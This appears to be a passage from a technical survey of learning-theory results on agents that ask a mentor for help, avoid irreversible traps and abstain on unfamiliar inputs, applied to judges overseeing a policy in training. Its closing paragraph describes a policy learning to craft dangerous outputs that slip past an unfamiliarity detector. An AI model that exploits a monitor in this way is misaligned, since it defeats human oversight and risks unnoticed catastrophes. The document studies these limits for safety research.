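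For inputs described by a single number and a run of a million rounds, the formulas give roughly 100 wrong actions, each adding a risk of 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. With n numbers per input and T rounds, regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives these powers for a million rounds. Constants and logarithms would make the actual bounds worse, and the factor log T alone would raise the first entry to about 0.14.

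| Numbers describing each input | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of rounds in which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 4,096, as in LASeR's embeddings | over 0.99 | 99.9% |

The theorem therefore shows that the goal is achievable in principle, but it is of little use to a developer whose inputs are long texts, unless a much shorter description captures what matters about them. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it is worthless if the mentor is a careless reviewer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

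### Traps

An irreversible mistake can also leave the agent alive but permanently worse off. In Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, an agent receives a reward of 1 per round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes b, it falls into a trap and receives 0 forever. In a second environment, the actions have opposite effects. An agent that can't tell the environments apart has no safe first move, and in at least one of them its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

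Ordinary regret does not count this loss, because every action is equally bad once the agent is in the trap. Kosoy instead compares the agent with the best strategy from the start, as policy regret does, and lets the agent delegate any decision to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability ε. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It acts by itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the adviser would sometimes take the same action. Such an action cannot lead into a trap, because the adviser never enters one.

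If the agent plans over a horizon of h rounds, total regret is of order h^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order h^(1/4). For h = 10,000, h^(3/4) is 1,000 and h^(1/4) is 10. But the regret bound also includes a factor that depends on the hypotheses and the adviser. With four hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, this factor is at least 16, so the bound is at least 16,000, which is more than the agent could lose.

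Kosoy's agent can do much better than its adviser, unlike the agent in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's work. The adviser may choose badly most of the time, as long as its choices are safe. An earlier version of Kosoy's framework also lets the adviser make some harmful choices while a disaster threatens. In some limiting cases, the agent almost surely averts a disaster that the adviser alone would almost surely fail to prevent.

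Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, remove the restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses. They run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. A wrong action can lose at most the rewards of all the remaining rounds, so this regret is at most about T times the added risk of catastrophe. The bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which they describe as barely slower than T when n is large. Starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

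### A policy that seeks out unfamiliar cases

None of these papers is about a panel of judges, but the mentor model fits one fairly well. The agent corresponds to the aggregate that decides whether to let an output through, and the mentor to a human reviewer. The inputs come from a policy in training, which makes the assumptions about them less likely to hold.

Smoothness is likely to be the first assumption to fail. If training concentrates the policy's outputs in 0.1% of the input space, σ is at most 0.001 and the regret bound grows a thousandfold, so the 0.01 in the table becomes 10. Finite Littlestone dimension would avoid this problem, but even the class of rules that flag every score above some threshold has infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing scores between the highest known safe one and the lowest known dangerous one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show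 that the mentor problem is still solvable for some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension and leave the general case open.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) models unfamiliar inputs directly. An adversary inserts any inputs it likes into a random stream of ordinary ones, but their labels stay truthful. The learner may abstain, and abstaining counts against it only on ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and some rule in a class of VC dimension d is always right, it can keep its mistakes to

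d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

with at most 2T/β unnecessary abstentions on average, for any positive β. With d = 1 and T = 10,000, setting β = T allows 32 mistakes and two unnecessary abstentions. At β = 20 the limit is still 10 mistakes, and the learner may abstain on up to 1,000 ordinary inputs.

A developer could treat the starting policy's outputs as the ordinary distribution and anything training adds as inserted, but blocking every new output would then carry no penalty, even though training is meant to produce new and better outputs. If the learner doesn't know the ordinary distribution, Blanchard and colleagues show that keeping mistakes to order T^α over T rounds may require it to abstain unnecessarily about dT^(1−α) times. A constant limit on mistakes can therefore mean abstaining on a constant share of ordinary inputs. Their guarantee against an adversary that reacts to the learner is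 much weaker. For linear rules in ten dimensions and a million rounds, one term of the bound is about 50 billion before constants.

In the mentor model, unfamiliar outputs mainly take up the reviewer's time, provided that the agent recognises them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues assume that the agent measures distances perfectly, and they note that reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. Plaut adds in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied it much less for agents than for tasks such as image classification. Training makes detection harder, because if outputs that escape review earn more reward, the policy learns to write dangerous outputs that the detector places close to familiar ones. The detector is then another judge that the policy can exploit, and its failure may go unnoticed until a catastrophe occurs.
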